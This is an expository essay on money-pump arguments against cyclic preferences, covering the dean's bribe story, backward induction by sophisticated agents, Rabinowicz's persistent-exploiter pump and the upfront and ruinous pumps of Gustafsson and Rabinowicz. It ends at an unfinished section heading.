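# How strong an exploiter must be to run a money pump against a sophisticated agent

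## What a money pump is and what an exploiter brings to it

A money pump is a set of offers under which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. The exploiter is the party that makes the offers and gains from them. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational if it lets someone else take an agent's money for nothing. The usual target is cyclic preferences, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out such cycles, and the money pump is the most familiar argument for doing so.

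The classic example concerns an academic job. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a short book defending the method, sets it in 1955, when a dean has three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate already has the offer of A. He prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, but he prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The dean has learned of these preferences. For a $20 bribe he exchanges A for C, for another $20 he exchanges C for B, and for a third $20 he exchanges B for A. The candidate now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is offering him C again.

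The story goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. In that version, a "cynical department head" deals with a Mr. S., who starts from the assistant professorship. Mr. S. has paid two $25 bribes when the department head calls him back with a third proposal, according to the passage quoted by Levy (2014) in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Before this point, the 1955 paper has already argued that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the posts, because whichever he takes, he prefers another. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, therefore reads the bribes as an illustration of inconsistent choice and not as an argument from exploitation. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

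### The standard pump

In the standard money pump, the agent starts with A and faces at most three offers. The exploiter first offers C in exchange for A. If the agent accepts, the exploiter offers B for C, and if the agent accepts again, the exploiter offers A− for B. Any refusal ends the series, and the agent keeps what it holds. The decision tree therefore has three forks and four possible endings. The agent ends with A if it refuses the first offer, C if it refuses the second, B if it refuses the third, and A− if it accepts all three.

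A− is a souring of A, which means A made slightly worse, usually by a small payment. For example, contract A with a $20 bribe attached is a souring of contract A. The loss need not be money, but the agent must care about it enough to prefer A to A−, and it must be small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. Gustafsson argues that some such A− must exist because an agent that strictly prefers A to B should be willing to give up something, however little, to have A instead. Without this premise, an agent could escape every pump by never accepting a loss to make an exchange. The premise looks doubtful for an agent that cares only about indivisible things, such as whole cents, so for that case he substitutes a lottery between A and A−. The exploiter then gains only some of the time but still risks nothing.

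A myopic agent judges each offer as if it were the last. It prefers C to A, so it trades A for C. It then trades C for B, which it prefers to C, and B for A−, which it prefers to B. It ends with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

The dean's scheme differs from this in charging for every exchange. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, works out what such a scheme requires. Let each exchange cost a small amount ε, and let ≻ stand for "is preferred to". One round takes 3ε from the agent, and it works only if the payments never outweigh the preferences they feed on:

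A − 3ε ≻ B − 2ε ≻ C − ε ≻ A ≻ A − 3ε

Here A − 3ε means having A and having paid 3ε in total. A pump of k rounds brings in 3kε, provided that the agent keeps the same preferences among the three goods as its payments add up. If it always does, the exploiter can continue until the agent is ruined. The total matters a good deal to an exploiter with costs of its own, but it hardly matters to the argument about rationality, since paying anything for what one could have kept is bad enough.

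### How preferences come to run in a circle

Each preference in a cycle may have a sensible reason behind it, even though the cycle can look like a mere blunder. Gustafsson gives the case of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. Where she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down. So she prefers one lump (A) to two (B), and two to three (C). But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and because she has a sweet tooth, she prefers three to one, which makes her preferences cyclic.

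According to Rabinowicz, many preference cycles arise because people compare options two at a time and in several respects. Suppose an agent compares options in three respects and prefers whichever is better in more of them. From best to worst, the options rank A, B, C in the first respect, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Then A beats B in two respects, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the agent's preferences form a cycle. Cycles can arise even with larger majorities. Rabinowicz constructs one with a hundred options and a hundred respects, in which every option is better than its predecessor in ninety-nine respects.

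An agent's preferences can also form a cycle without her counting the respects in which one option is better than another. In an example that Rabinowicz takes from the philosopher George Schumm, someone chooses between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She can tell shades of a colour apart only when they differ enough. She prefers one box to another if it is better in some colour and no worse in any. Three boxes can form a cycle if the red balls decide one comparison, the blue balls another and the green balls the third, while the other two colours look the same to her each time.

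### How the agent decides

Whether the exploiter gets paid depends on more than the agent's preferences. Two agents with the same cyclic preferences can respond differently to the same offers, depending on how far ahead they look and how they act on what they foresee.

A naive agent picks the best of all the plans open to it without asking whether it will later depart from that plan. With cyclic preferences, "the best" needs a definition, because for each of the four endings of the standard pump there is another that the agent prefers. Gustafsson uses a rule that excludes an ending only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that ending and to everything it likes less than that ending. The rule excludes A−, since the agent prefers A both to A− and to B, the only ending it likes less than A−. The rule permits A, B and C. A naive agent may therefore set out to get B and accept the first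 two exchanges. When the last offer comes, it can only choose between B and A−, and it takes A−, so it has paid without planning to. The exploiter cannot count on this outcome, because the rule would equally have allowed the agent to plan on keeping A.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now. It does this by backward induction, working from the last choice back to the first. In the standard pump, it sees that if it held B at the final offer, it would accept A−, so trading C for B would leave it with A−. This foresight defeats the standard pump, but an exploiter can still get a sophisticated agent to pay by repeating the offers it refuses or by asking for payment at the start.

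This reasoning relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational now depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent that holds B and is offered A− can reach only those two things. It could have had A for nothing earlier, but the principle makes that irrelevant, and the agent should take A−.

A resolute agent carries out a plan it has adopted even where it would otherwise choose differently. If it has decided to refuse every offer, it turns down C and keeps A, even though it prefers C to A and would otherwise have traded. The philosopher Edward McClennen has argued that resoluteness is a better policy than sophistication. Some versions of resoluteness conflict with separability, because they let a past decision override the agent's current preferences among the options still available.

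### What the exploiter brings

The dean in the story has many advantages, which readers can easily overlook because the story is mostly about the candidate's folly.

The exploiter needs to know the candidate's preferences, which an unnamed source has told him. If he had offered B in exchange for A, the candidate would have refused, and in the standard pump one refusal ends the trading. He also needs some idea of how much the candidate will pay, since someone who would pay $20 for a better contract may refuse to pay $400. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments*, which discusses Gustafsson's book, adds that the exploiter must be right about what the agent counts as an outcome. Someone who repeatedly pays to move between the same few cities looks like a victim, but she may want the moving itself.

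The dean also knows which offers are coming, and the candidate does not. An argument about rationality cannot rely on this advantage, because rational people also lose to those who know more than they do, so such a loss proves nothing about anyone's preferences. Rabinowicz therefore imposes an equal-knowledge condition, which requires the agent to know at least as much as the exploiter, including any definite plan the exploiter is following. In *Levi on money pumps and diachronic Dutch books*, the exploiter is a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. (A Dutch book, the counterpart of a money pump for beliefs, is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee it a loss.) The condition applies to exploiters in philosophical arguments, but a swindler who simply wants the money has no reason to respect it.

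Power over the offers is separate from knowledge of them. A candidate who thinks the dean will put the contracts away after one refusal has different reasons for accepting or refusing than a candidate who expects the same proposal again tomorrow. A persistent exploiter is one that the agent knows will repeat or continue its offers after a refusal. To be persistent, an exploiter must be able to commit to further offers, and the agent must believe the commitment.

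The exploiter needs to predict more about some agents than others. A myopic agent always chooses whichever of the two options in front of it it prefers, so anyone who knows its preferences can predict the whole sequence of choices. The naive agent above is harder to predict because its preferences permit several plans, and the exploiter cannot infer from those preferences which plan the agent will pick.

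The exploiter in the dean's office needs little computing power, because there are only three contracts and someone has already reported the cycle. An exploiter that must search for a cycle among a hundred options may have to examine up to 4,950 pairs. If the agent is sophisticated, the exploiter must also work through its tree of offers beforehand to make sure that the agent, reasoning by backward induction, will pay rather than refuse.

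The exploiter also needs goods or capital to trade with. The dean must be able to hand over contracts C and B, and he takes a risk each time he does. If the candidate takes C and leaves, the dean has $20, but the university owes $1,000 more in salary for a less senior professor. Gustafsson rejects one proposed pump for a similar reason. In that pump, the agent ends up paying for A, B or C whatever it does, but nobody can predict which. If the agent starts with A, the exploiter might have to give up B or C to collect a small fee, and so might lose on the deal.

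An exploiter needs few of these advantages against a myopic agent. It must know the cycle and roughly how much each exchange is worth to the agent, and it must have the goods. It doesn't need to hide the later offers, since a myopic agent would still pay the same if the dean read out all three at the start. The exploiter needs more against other agents, and how much more affects what a successful pump proves. The blogger worries that an exploiter with a large enough advantage, such as foresight that the agent lacks or control over how the agent interprets the offers, could exploit almost anyone, whatever their preferences. Assessing that worry requires knowing which advantages the exploiter needs against each kind of agent, whether myopic, naive, sophisticated or resolute.

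## The view that an agent who sees the pump coming can stop it

The candidate in the dean's office pays three times because he treats each contract as the last one he will see. In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), Frederic Schick objected that nobody has to behave like this. Once someone with cyclic preferences sees where the offers lead, "he may well reject the offer and thus stop the pump" (quoted by Rabinowicz). The agent can do this and keep its cyclic preferences, because it may want each exchange considered by itself but need not want all three together. Schick made a similar point about Dutch books, that an agent can find every bet in a set fair and still turn down the set because it can work out that the bets together lose money whatever happens.

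Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and illustrates it with Jones, who has a pint of vanilla ice cream and cyclic preferences among three flavours. Before any trading starts, an ice-cream seller called Mr Whippee tells her every trade he will offer, including the last one, which returns her own vanilla, and says he will then repeat the cycle. Jones can reason that if she refuses the first trade, she will have her vanilla and all her money, whereas if she accepts, she will eventually have her vanilla and no money. So she refuses.

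Jones assumes without justification that she will keep accepting trades after the first. If she can foresee the loss at the first trade, she can also foresee it at the second, and she might refuse that trade and keep a flavour she prefers to vanilla. To decide whether to accept the first trade, she must predict where she would stop, and the usual method is backward induction.

### Solving the standard pump backwards

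*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) applies the method to the standard pump. The agent knows in advance that the exploiter will offer C, B and A−, in that order, and that any refusal ends the series. The solution also assumes that the agent prefers C to A−, which is plausible because the agent prefers C even to A.

At the third offer, the agent would hold B and could exchange it for A−. It prefers A− to B, so it would accept. No offers follow, so this step requires no prediction.

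At the second offer, the agent would hold C. If it accepted, it would get B, then trade B for A− at the next offer. Its choice is therefore between keeping C and ending up with A−, and it would refuse.

At the first offer, the agent holds A and knows that if it takes C, it will refuse to trade any further. So it is choosing between A and C, and it accepts the offer because it prefers C.

The agent makes one trade and stops with C. If the exploiter charges a small amount ε for each exchange, as the dean does by taking bribes, the agent pays once instead of three times and ends with C − ε. This is an ordinary purchase, since the agent could not have got C for free.

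Rabinowicz also considers an agent that prefers A− to C, as cyclic preferences allow. This agent would accept the second and third offers, so accepting the first would leave it with A−. It therefore refuses the first offer and keeps A. Whether the agent prefers C or A− affects where it stops, but in either case it avoids paying for what it could have kept.

McClennen made this result part of a broader criticism of pragmatic arguments. In *A critique of the pragmatic arguments*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he asks whether myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents all face the trouble described in money-pump arguments, or only some of them do. He concludes that the arguments "beg the question" by assuming a myopic agent. His targets include arguments for the independence principle, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each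 is mixed with the same third gamble. In the next chapter, *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, McClennen defines the trouble as choosing a plan when another available plan would certainly have turned out better. An agent who ends with A− when it could have kept A is in trouble by this definition, but one who ends with C is not, because it prefers C to A.

Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, also treated foresight as a defence for agents whose preferences break the rules of expected utility theory, and argued that it stops the standard pump. But he disagreed with McClennen about what a successful pump would show. Rabinowicz already doubted that being open to exploitation would show cyclic preferences to be irrational, a doubt McClennen had not expressed.

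### Why a longer series does not help

Rabinowicz proves that making more offers does not help the exploiter as long as a refusal ends the series. His proof covers a cycle of any number of options, repeated for any number of rounds, with a payment of ε for each exchange.

He first shows that a sophisticated agent never ends up with something it ranks below its starting point. The agent can refuse the first offer and keep what it has, so it accepts only if it prefers the outcome that accepting will lead to. Since it predicts its later choices correctly, it gets that outcome. So it either makes no trades or ends up with something it prefers to what it had.

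This does not yet rule out a costly detour. The agent might go right round the cycle and end with C − 4ε, which it may prefer to A even though it could have stopped earlier with C − ε. To exclude this, number the options in the order of the offers, so that the agent starts with X₁, trades it for X₂, and so on up to Xₙ, after which the exploiter offers X₁ again. Suppose that the agent completes the round. It then ends with one of the options, Xᵢ, after m trades, where m is at least n. But during the first round it had already held Xᵢ after only i − 1 trades. If it had refused the next offer at that point, it would have had the same thing for less:

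Xᵢ − (i − 1)ε ≻ Xᵢ − mε

An agent that foresaw the more expensive outcome would have refused then. So a sophisticated agent always stops before completing the first round.

A pump with two rounds, and so six offers, illustrates the result. The table is easiest to read from the bottom up, because each choice depends on the ones below it. The table assumes that the payments are too small to change the agent's preferences among the three goods.

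| Offer | The agent would hold | The exploiter would offer | Accepting would lead to | The agent would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C − ε | B − 2ε | refuse |
| 2 | C − ε | B − 2ε | B − 2ε | accept |
| 3 | B − 2ε | A − 3ε | C − 4ε | refuse |
| 4 | A − 3ε | C − 4ε | C − 4ε | accept |
| 5 | C − 4ε | B − 5ε | A − 6ε | refuse |
| 6 | B − 5ε | A − 6ε | A − 6ε | accept |

The agent refuses the first offer and keeps A. With three offers, the exploiter at least made one sale. With six, it makes none.

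One objection is that backward induction has the agent predict rational choices even at offers it could reach only by choosing irrationally. After one such mistake, it would have some reason to expect another. Rabinowicz answers that this doesn't matter in the three-offer pump. A rational agent reaches the first two offers, so the third is the only one that takes an earlier mistake to reach, and the choice there doesn't depend on any later choice.

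The objection is stronger against the six-offer pump, where the agent refuses the first offer because of what it would do at five later offers that it should never reach. Rabinowicz thinks an agent firmly confident in its own reasoning could dismiss a few past lapses as isolated mistakes, provided the pump is not too long. Even if the agent lost that confidence, the exploiter would not automatically profit. It would still need to know which mistakes the agent expected to make, since the agent's choice at the first offer would depend on that expectation.

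### Why a fair pump has to be announced

All of this reasoning requires the agent to know the offers in advance. An exploiter can easily prevent that by keeping quiet, as the dean does. The equal-knowledge condition rules this out. Rabinowicz justifies the condition on the grounds that a money-pump argument must show that the agent's preferences work against it by its own standards, given the information it has. A loss caused by missing information doesn't show that. For example, someone who sells her shares the day before a takeover, to a buyer who knows about it, does badly, but her preferences may be perfectly orderly.

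Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, accepts the condition and requires that the agent know the whole decision problem beforehand. Mr Whippee meets this requirement by announcing his trades.

On the foresight view, a sophisticated agent won't complete the cycle of trades if the exploiter announces the standard pump. The exploiter may get paid if it keeps the offers secret, but that payment is no evidence that the agent's preferences are irrational.

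To complete the pump, the exploiter must hide each later offer until the agent has accepted the one before it, and the agent must believe each time that no further offer is coming. Suppose the agent learns of the first two offers but not the third. It expects that if it takes C, it will then trade C for B. It prefers A to B, so it refuses the first offer. Suppose instead that the exploiter hides both later offers until the agent has accepted C, then reveals them together. The agent sees that taking B would lead to A−, so it keeps C.

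Such a belief is hard to sustain. Schick allowed for an agent who notices the pump only after it has started and then refuses "to pay for any further deals", as Dougherty quotes him. If the academic candidate notices after one round, he loses only $60. The exploiter's income from such an agent depends on how long he takes to notice the pump, even if his preferences stay cyclic.

### When the agent refuses and the offers continue

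An agent who notices the pump and stops trading has escaped only one exploiter. In an online discussion of money pumps, one participant replied that there is no reason to expect only one, because once others learn that an agent is vulnerable, a group of clever traders could take turns taking its money over many years.

How well this reply works depends on what the agent can foresee. If the agent learns only to avoid a particular trader, each new trader can start with information the agent lacks, and the losses add up. Another participant suggested that the agent could instead track whether it was losing money overall, across all traders. It might lose a round or two before it noticed the pattern, but after that a new trader would have no advantage over the old one.

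Rabinowicz's proof does not depend on who makes the offers. If three traders make one offer each and a refusal ends the series, an agent that knows the whole sequence of traders in advance faces the standard pump and can stop it in the same way.

The traders might also know nothing of each other. One offers C for A, another later offers B for C, and a third sells A for B and a small payment. None of them has a secret or a plan, so none knows more than the agent, yet the agent can still end up with A−. The equal-knowledge condition doesn't exclude this case, but Gustafsson's requirement does, because the agent did not know what decision problem it faced. Rabinowicz's reason for the condition also applies here, since the agent lost through ignorance, even though the traders were ignorant too. An agent that wants to keep its money still has reason to worry about such a loss, whether or not the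 loss shows that it is irrational.

The reply is strongest if refusing one trader brings the next one with the same offer, so that the traders together amount to a persistent exploiter. An agent that turns down C can then no longer count on keeping A. Dougherty points out that the foresight response depends on the agent being able to keep what it has by refusing. Both parts of Rabinowicz's proof depend on this too. In the first part, he assumes that the agent can secure its starting point by refusing the first offer, and in the second, he assumes that it can stop with Xᵢ when it first holds it. Neither assumption is safe if the offers continue after a refusal.

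Rabinowicz gave up the view that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences. In autumn 1997, he found a pump with a persistent exploiter that works against an agent using backward induction. Sobel (2001), who holds that some cyclic preferences are reasonable, compares this pump with the standard one in *Money Pumps*, using an imagined agent called George. Backward induction protects George from the standard pump but lets Rabinowicz's pump ruin him. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argued more generally that knowing the schedule of offers is not enough to protect an agent who decides on each offer separately when it arrives. The foresight defence therefore works against an exploiter who must stop at the first refusal, but one who can commit to coming back may profit even after announcing every offer in advance.

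## The view that an exploiter who controls the offers needs no secret

An agent can stop the standard pump by refusing an offer, which ends the series and leaves the agent with what it has. Rabinowicz's pump with a persistent exploiter removes this protection. The exploiter announces that it will make exactly three offers, whatever the agent answers. Each offer depends on what the agent holds: C to an agent with A, B to an agent with C, and A− to an agent with B. An agent that refuses therefore gets the same offer again, until the exploiter has made all three offers.

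The agent hears all of this beforehand, so the exploiter meets the equal-knowledge condition. The exploiter's only advantage is that it controls the offers, and that is enough to make a sophisticated agent pay.

### Three offers that survive a refusal

Three offers, each with two possible answers, give a tree with seven choice points, or nodes. The table uses the numbering of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, who simplify the pump by charging only for the trade from B to A−. The easiest nodes to start with are 4 to 7, where the agent faces the final offer.

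| Node | Earlier answers | The agent holds | The exploiter offers | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | The agent would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | C | A− | B | accept |
| 2 | accept | C | B | A− | B | accept |
| 3 | refuse | A | C | B | C | accept |
| 4 | accept, accept | B | A− | A− | B | accept |
| 5 | accept, refuse | C | B | B | C | accept |
| 6 | refuse, accept | C | B | B | C | accept |
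| 7 | refuse, refuse | A | C | C | A | accept |

At each of the four possible final offers, the agent has no later choices to predict and is offered something it prefers to what it holds, so it would accept. At node 2, it expects to end with A− if it takes B and with B if it keeps C. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts. At node 3, it would accept because accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C. At node 1, accepting leads through nodes 2 and 4 to A−, while refusing leads through nodes 3 and 6 to B, so it accepts there too. The agent therefore accepts all three offers it receives and ends with A−, although it began with A.

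The agent could have kept A by refusing three times. But it can't rely on itself to do so, because at node 7 it would trade A for C, the last offer. Refusing the first offer would in fact leave it with B, and it would rather pay than end up with B.

If an agent cannot end the trading by refusing, every extra offer brings the exploiter another payment. Rabinowicz proves that such an agent accepts at every stage, whatever it has done before, for a cycle of any length and any number of stages. The agent pays ε for each exchange. The options are again numbered in the order of the offers, and the agent prefers each option to the one before it and X₁ to the last.

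At the last stage this is clearly true. Now take any earlier stage, with m stages still to come, and suppose that the agent would accept at all of those. Let k be the number of trades it has already made. If it refuses now, it will make m more trades and end with some option Xᵢ, having paid (m + k)ε. If it accepts, it will make one trade more and end with the next option in the cycle, having paid one more ε. It prefers the second result:

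Xᵢ₊₁ − (m + k + 1)ε ≻ Xᵢ − (m + k)ε

So it accepts at this stage too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage. Refusing an offer only leaves the agent one step further back in the cycle when the offers run out. With 300 offers at $1 each, the exploiter takes $300 from an agent that has known the whole schedule from the start. As in the dean's scheme, this works only if the payments never outweigh the agent's preferences.

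Some agents with cyclic preferences could choose sensibly from the full set of options, for instance by treating A, B and C as equally good when all three are available. Rabinowicz notes that this doesn't help them here, because each offer presents only two options. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had made a similar point about persistent bookmakers in 1993.

### What the agent expects of itself after a mistake

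Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden all objected in the late 1980s that an agent may stop trusting itself after a mistake. The objection is stronger against this pump. A rational agent accepts the first offer, so an agent at node 3 has already made a mistake, yet the solution requires it to be sure that it will choose rationally at nodes 6 and 7. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the agent might also become less rational, since bad choices can turn into a habit.

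Dougherty points out that Rabinowicz's answer for the standard pump does not cover this one, though Rabinowicz thought it did, because node 3 comes after a mistake and still has choices ahead of it. Node 7 is a worse problem, since the agent reaches it only by making two consecutive mistakes. An agent that is fairly confident in its own rationality might think two isolated mistakes too much of a coincidence, and conclude that it has some tendency to choose badly. Rabinowicz also replies that a firmly confident agent would dismiss the mistakes, but this limits the pump to agents with that confidence.

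Gustafsson shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would foolishly refuse the next two and end with C. It also expects that if it refused the first offer, it would accept the next two and end with B. It prefers B to C, so it should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would be irrational, so the agent expects to refuse foolishly only after an irrational move. These expectations are odd but consistent with one another.

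This agent does rather badly, because it ends with B when it could have had A. But it hasn't paid anything, and the exploiter has only swapped B for A.

### Paying at the start

Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, described a series of offers in which an agent defeats itself even without such confidence after mistakes. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also prefers C to A+, which is A plus a little money. It starts with A and can trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A+, but a refusal ends the series. At the last offer the agent would keep C. At the second it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would keep B. At the first it is therefore choosing between A and B, and keeps A. It misses A+, which it could have had by accepting all three offers.

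Backward induction recommends refusing at every choice here, and any refusal ends the series. This makes it a BI-terminating problem, meaning one in which every recommended move is final. Once the agent follows the recommendation, it has no further choices to make, so what it would do after a mistake matters little.

But nobody profits from the centipede, because an agent that forgoes free money pays no one. Rabinowicz believed at the time that taking money from the agent would require a problem that was not BI-terminating, and he repeated this in 2014. He and Gustafsson showed in 2020 that this was wrong by modifying the centipede. They replaced the gain from accepting the last offer with a cost for accepting the first, and let acceptances rather than refusals end the series.

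In the resulting upfront pump, the agent starts with A. The exploiter announces that it will offer A−, then B, then C, each in exchange for A. Accepting any of these ends the series, and an agent that refuses all three keeps A. The agent accepts the first offer, which means giving money away, because it predicts its later choices. At the third offer, it would trade A for C. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, it is therefore choosing between A− and B, and it takes A−, in effect paying the exploiter to avoid being offered B.

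Gustafsson and Rabinowicz defend this solution with a proof by contradiction, which Gustafsson later refined. The proof assumes only that, at any offer the agent can reach without making a mistake, it chooses rationally and trusts itself to choose rationally at the other offers it can reach without a mistake. It assumes nothing about the agent after a mistake.

The agent cannot reach all three offers without making a mistake. It can reach the third only by refusing B at the second. But at the second offer it foresees that it would take C at the third, and since it prefers B to C, refusing B would be a mistake.

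Suppose instead that the agent could reach the second offer without making a mistake. Going on to the third would be a mistake, so it would accept B. It would foresee this at the first offer, and since it prefers A− to B, refusing A− would be a mistake. But it can reach the second offer only by refusing A−, so this supposition fails as well. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational, and the agent has to pay.

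A critic might suspect that accepting A− is also irrational, which would leave the agent with no rational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that one can consistently suppose that accepting is rational. Accepting is clearly rational for an agent that expects to take B if it refuses.

The same kind of proof fails for the pump with repeated offers. Refusing the first offer leads at best to B, so a proof that refusing is a mistake would have to show that accepting leads to A−. But the agent faces two more choices after accepting, and if accepting were itself the mistake, it might make those choices badly too and end with C. Since it prefers B to C, refusing could then be rational.

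Someone might also defend the agent that pays. At the first offer, it can't make its later self turn down both B and C, so it can't secure A, and A− is the best it can get. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational for an agent with these preferences, but he criticizes the preferences because they are why the agent can't secure A.

Another defence is that the agent may prefer A− to B in general but prefer B to having A− when it could have kept A, in which case it would refuse the opening offer. Gustafsson replies that if agents could redescribe outcomes as finely as they liked, no sequence of choices would count against anyone's preferences. He holds that a rational agent must be indifferent between A− and A− with a missed chance of A. That may settle the matter for a theory of rationality, but an exploiter will still get no money from an agent who minds the missed chance.

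### From one payment to a million dollars

The upfront pump also works for longer cycles. If the agent prefers A₁ to A₂, A₂ to A₃ and so on down to Aₙ, and prefers Aₙ to A₁, the exploiter first offers a souring of A₁ and then A₂, A₃ and the rest in turn, and the agent again pays at once.

The exploiter can also take a larger amount. In the ruinous version, the agent starts with A and keeps it for free if it refuses every offer. The exploiter first offers that the agent keep A and pay $1,000,000.02, then offers B for $1,000,000.01, C for $1,000,000.00, and A for $999,999.99. The offers continue in this order, each costing a cent less than the one before it, until the last offer of C for one cent.

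At the last offer, the agent would pay a cent to have C instead of A. One step earlier, it would pay two cents for B, since it prefers B to C even when B costs a cent more. Working back through the series, it would rather take the current offer at each point than wait for the next. So it accepts the first offer and loses more than a million dollars. The problem is still BI-terminating, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz defend its solution by induction on the length of the series.

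They assume that the agent's preferences survive a difference of one cent however much the options cost. This is doubtful for real people. A professor who cares more about rank than about $500 may feel differently once he is a million dollars poorer. The exploiter must also be ready with a series of 100,000,002 offers, which would take more than three years to go through at one a second. The exploiter actually makes only the first offer, but the agent pays only because it believes in the others.

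### Pumps that try to avoid backward induction

Dougherty's deluxe pump relies on dominance, the principle that an agent should take an option that leaves it better off whatever else happens. Jones now begins with one unit each of goods A, B and C. The ice-cream seller offers her a unit of C for a unit of A and a small payment, then B for C, then A for B. He makes all three offers whatever she answers. If she accepts them all, she ends with the same three goods and less money.

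Jones can foresee this and should still accept. Suppose she expects to accept the second and third trades. If she also accepts the first, she will have one unit of each good and slightly less money. If she refuses it, she will have two units of A, one of B, none of C and all her money. The only difference is that by accepting she trades an A and the payment for a C, which she prefers. The same comparison holds for each of the other three ways she might answer the later offers, so she doesn't need to predict what she will do. Similar reasoning applies to the second and third trades.

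Dougherty acknowledges that this pump works on fewer agents. The goods must come in units, and the agent's preferences between single units must stay the same however many it already owns. The pump would not work on someone whose preferences among flavours are cyclic when she has one pint but not when she has two or more. It would also fail against the academic candidate, since he can hold only one post.

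Dominance also requires that accepting one trade does not affect whether Jones accepts the others. If accepting the first would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse and keep everything. Dougherty thinks the trades are independent in this way as long as her choices leave her preferences unchanged and she chooses only on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because a bad choice now might damage her rationality later, and she might then perversely turn down a trade just because she prefers it.

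John Cantwell's three-way pump of 2002 requires less foresight. The agent first picks one of three pairs (A− or B, B− or C, C− or A), then chooses one option from that pair. Whichever pair it picks, it prefers the soured option, so it always pays for something that was free in another pair. Gustafsson rejects this pump because the exploiter may have to hand over B or C to collect its fee. Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) had already made this criticism.

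According to Gustafsson, Ahmed's own proposal is a way of choosing called self-regulation, which helps the agent. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead through rational choices to a result it would not have picked from all the possible results. In the upfront pump, A− is such a result, because the agent would never pick it with A also available. So the agent refuses the first offer, and the exploiter gets nothing.

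Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent as well, so refusing is irrational. Ahmed answers that a self-regulating agent still avoids exploitation, even if someone can show that the agent is irrational. Gustafsson rightly calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational. But it matters to an exploiter, who collects no fee when the agent refuses, whether or not refusing is rational.

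Gustafsson also describes a pump against self-regulation that uses chance. The agent holds a ticket that will give it A, B or C with equal probability. The exploiter first offers to exchange it for a ticket with slightly soured prizes. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers the good that the agent prefers to its prize, soured twice. The agent would accept after any draw, so refusing the first exchange leaves it with an equal chance of A, B or C, each soured twice, which is worse than the once-soured ticket. Gustafsson argues that self-regulation can't forbid the first exchange, because the agent must end up with one of these two results, and both are worse than keeping the original ticket and its prize.

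An exploiter that uses lotteries needs the agent to accept its odds. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, raised this problem for an earlier pump by Gustafsson, which targets preferences that are intransitive but not cyclic. The agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C. Gustafsson combined the three goods into lotteries so that the agent's preferences over the lotteries would form a cycle. Mongin points out that the agent has its own beliefs about the events and may think one of them impossible, which can break the cycle. Its preferences may also depend on the events. For example, a climber might distinguish between three mountains if he is moderately fit, but be indifferent between them if he is very fit or unfit. Mongin concludes that the pump has a restricted range, not that it is invalid.

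Part of this also applies to the pump against self-regulation. An agent that believed the draw was rigged to produce A would refuse the soured ticket, because it would expect to trade its A for a soured C and be pleased with the result.

### A single choice from all three

In 2013 Gustafsson tried to do without a series of offers. In the version that Levy discusses, the department head makes Mr. S. choose once from all three posts. Whichever post he takes, he will prefer another, as Davidson and his colleagues pointed out before they brought in the bribes. Because he chooses only once, he has no series of offers to foresee.

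Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not settle what someone prefers when there are three options. He uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, and prefers staying at home to Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would look cowardly if the mountains were the alternative. With all three available, Maurice can happily go to Rome, which looks cultured and not cowardly. Gustafsson had replied in advance that it doesn't matter which option the agent picks, because it will prefer another option to whichever one it picks. Levy answers that this reply again uses preferences between pairs to judge a choice among three. The reply works only if someone who ever chooses A over B must never choose B when both are available, and Levy finds that assumption dubious.

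In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper objects that a single choice can reveal only one preference, so a cycle of preferences can show up only over several choices. The objection depends on the theory that preferences are whatever choices reveal. Gustafsson could reject that theory, but Piper thinks he would then need another way to explain how Mr. S. can choose one post while preferring a different one.

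This dispute matters little to the exploiter, who earns nothing from a single choice among three posts. But Levy's objection shows why the exploiter has to control what is on offer. If Maurice could ever choose from all three, he might settle on Rome and stop trading, so the exploiter has to offer him only two at a time.

### Fixing the order and being believed

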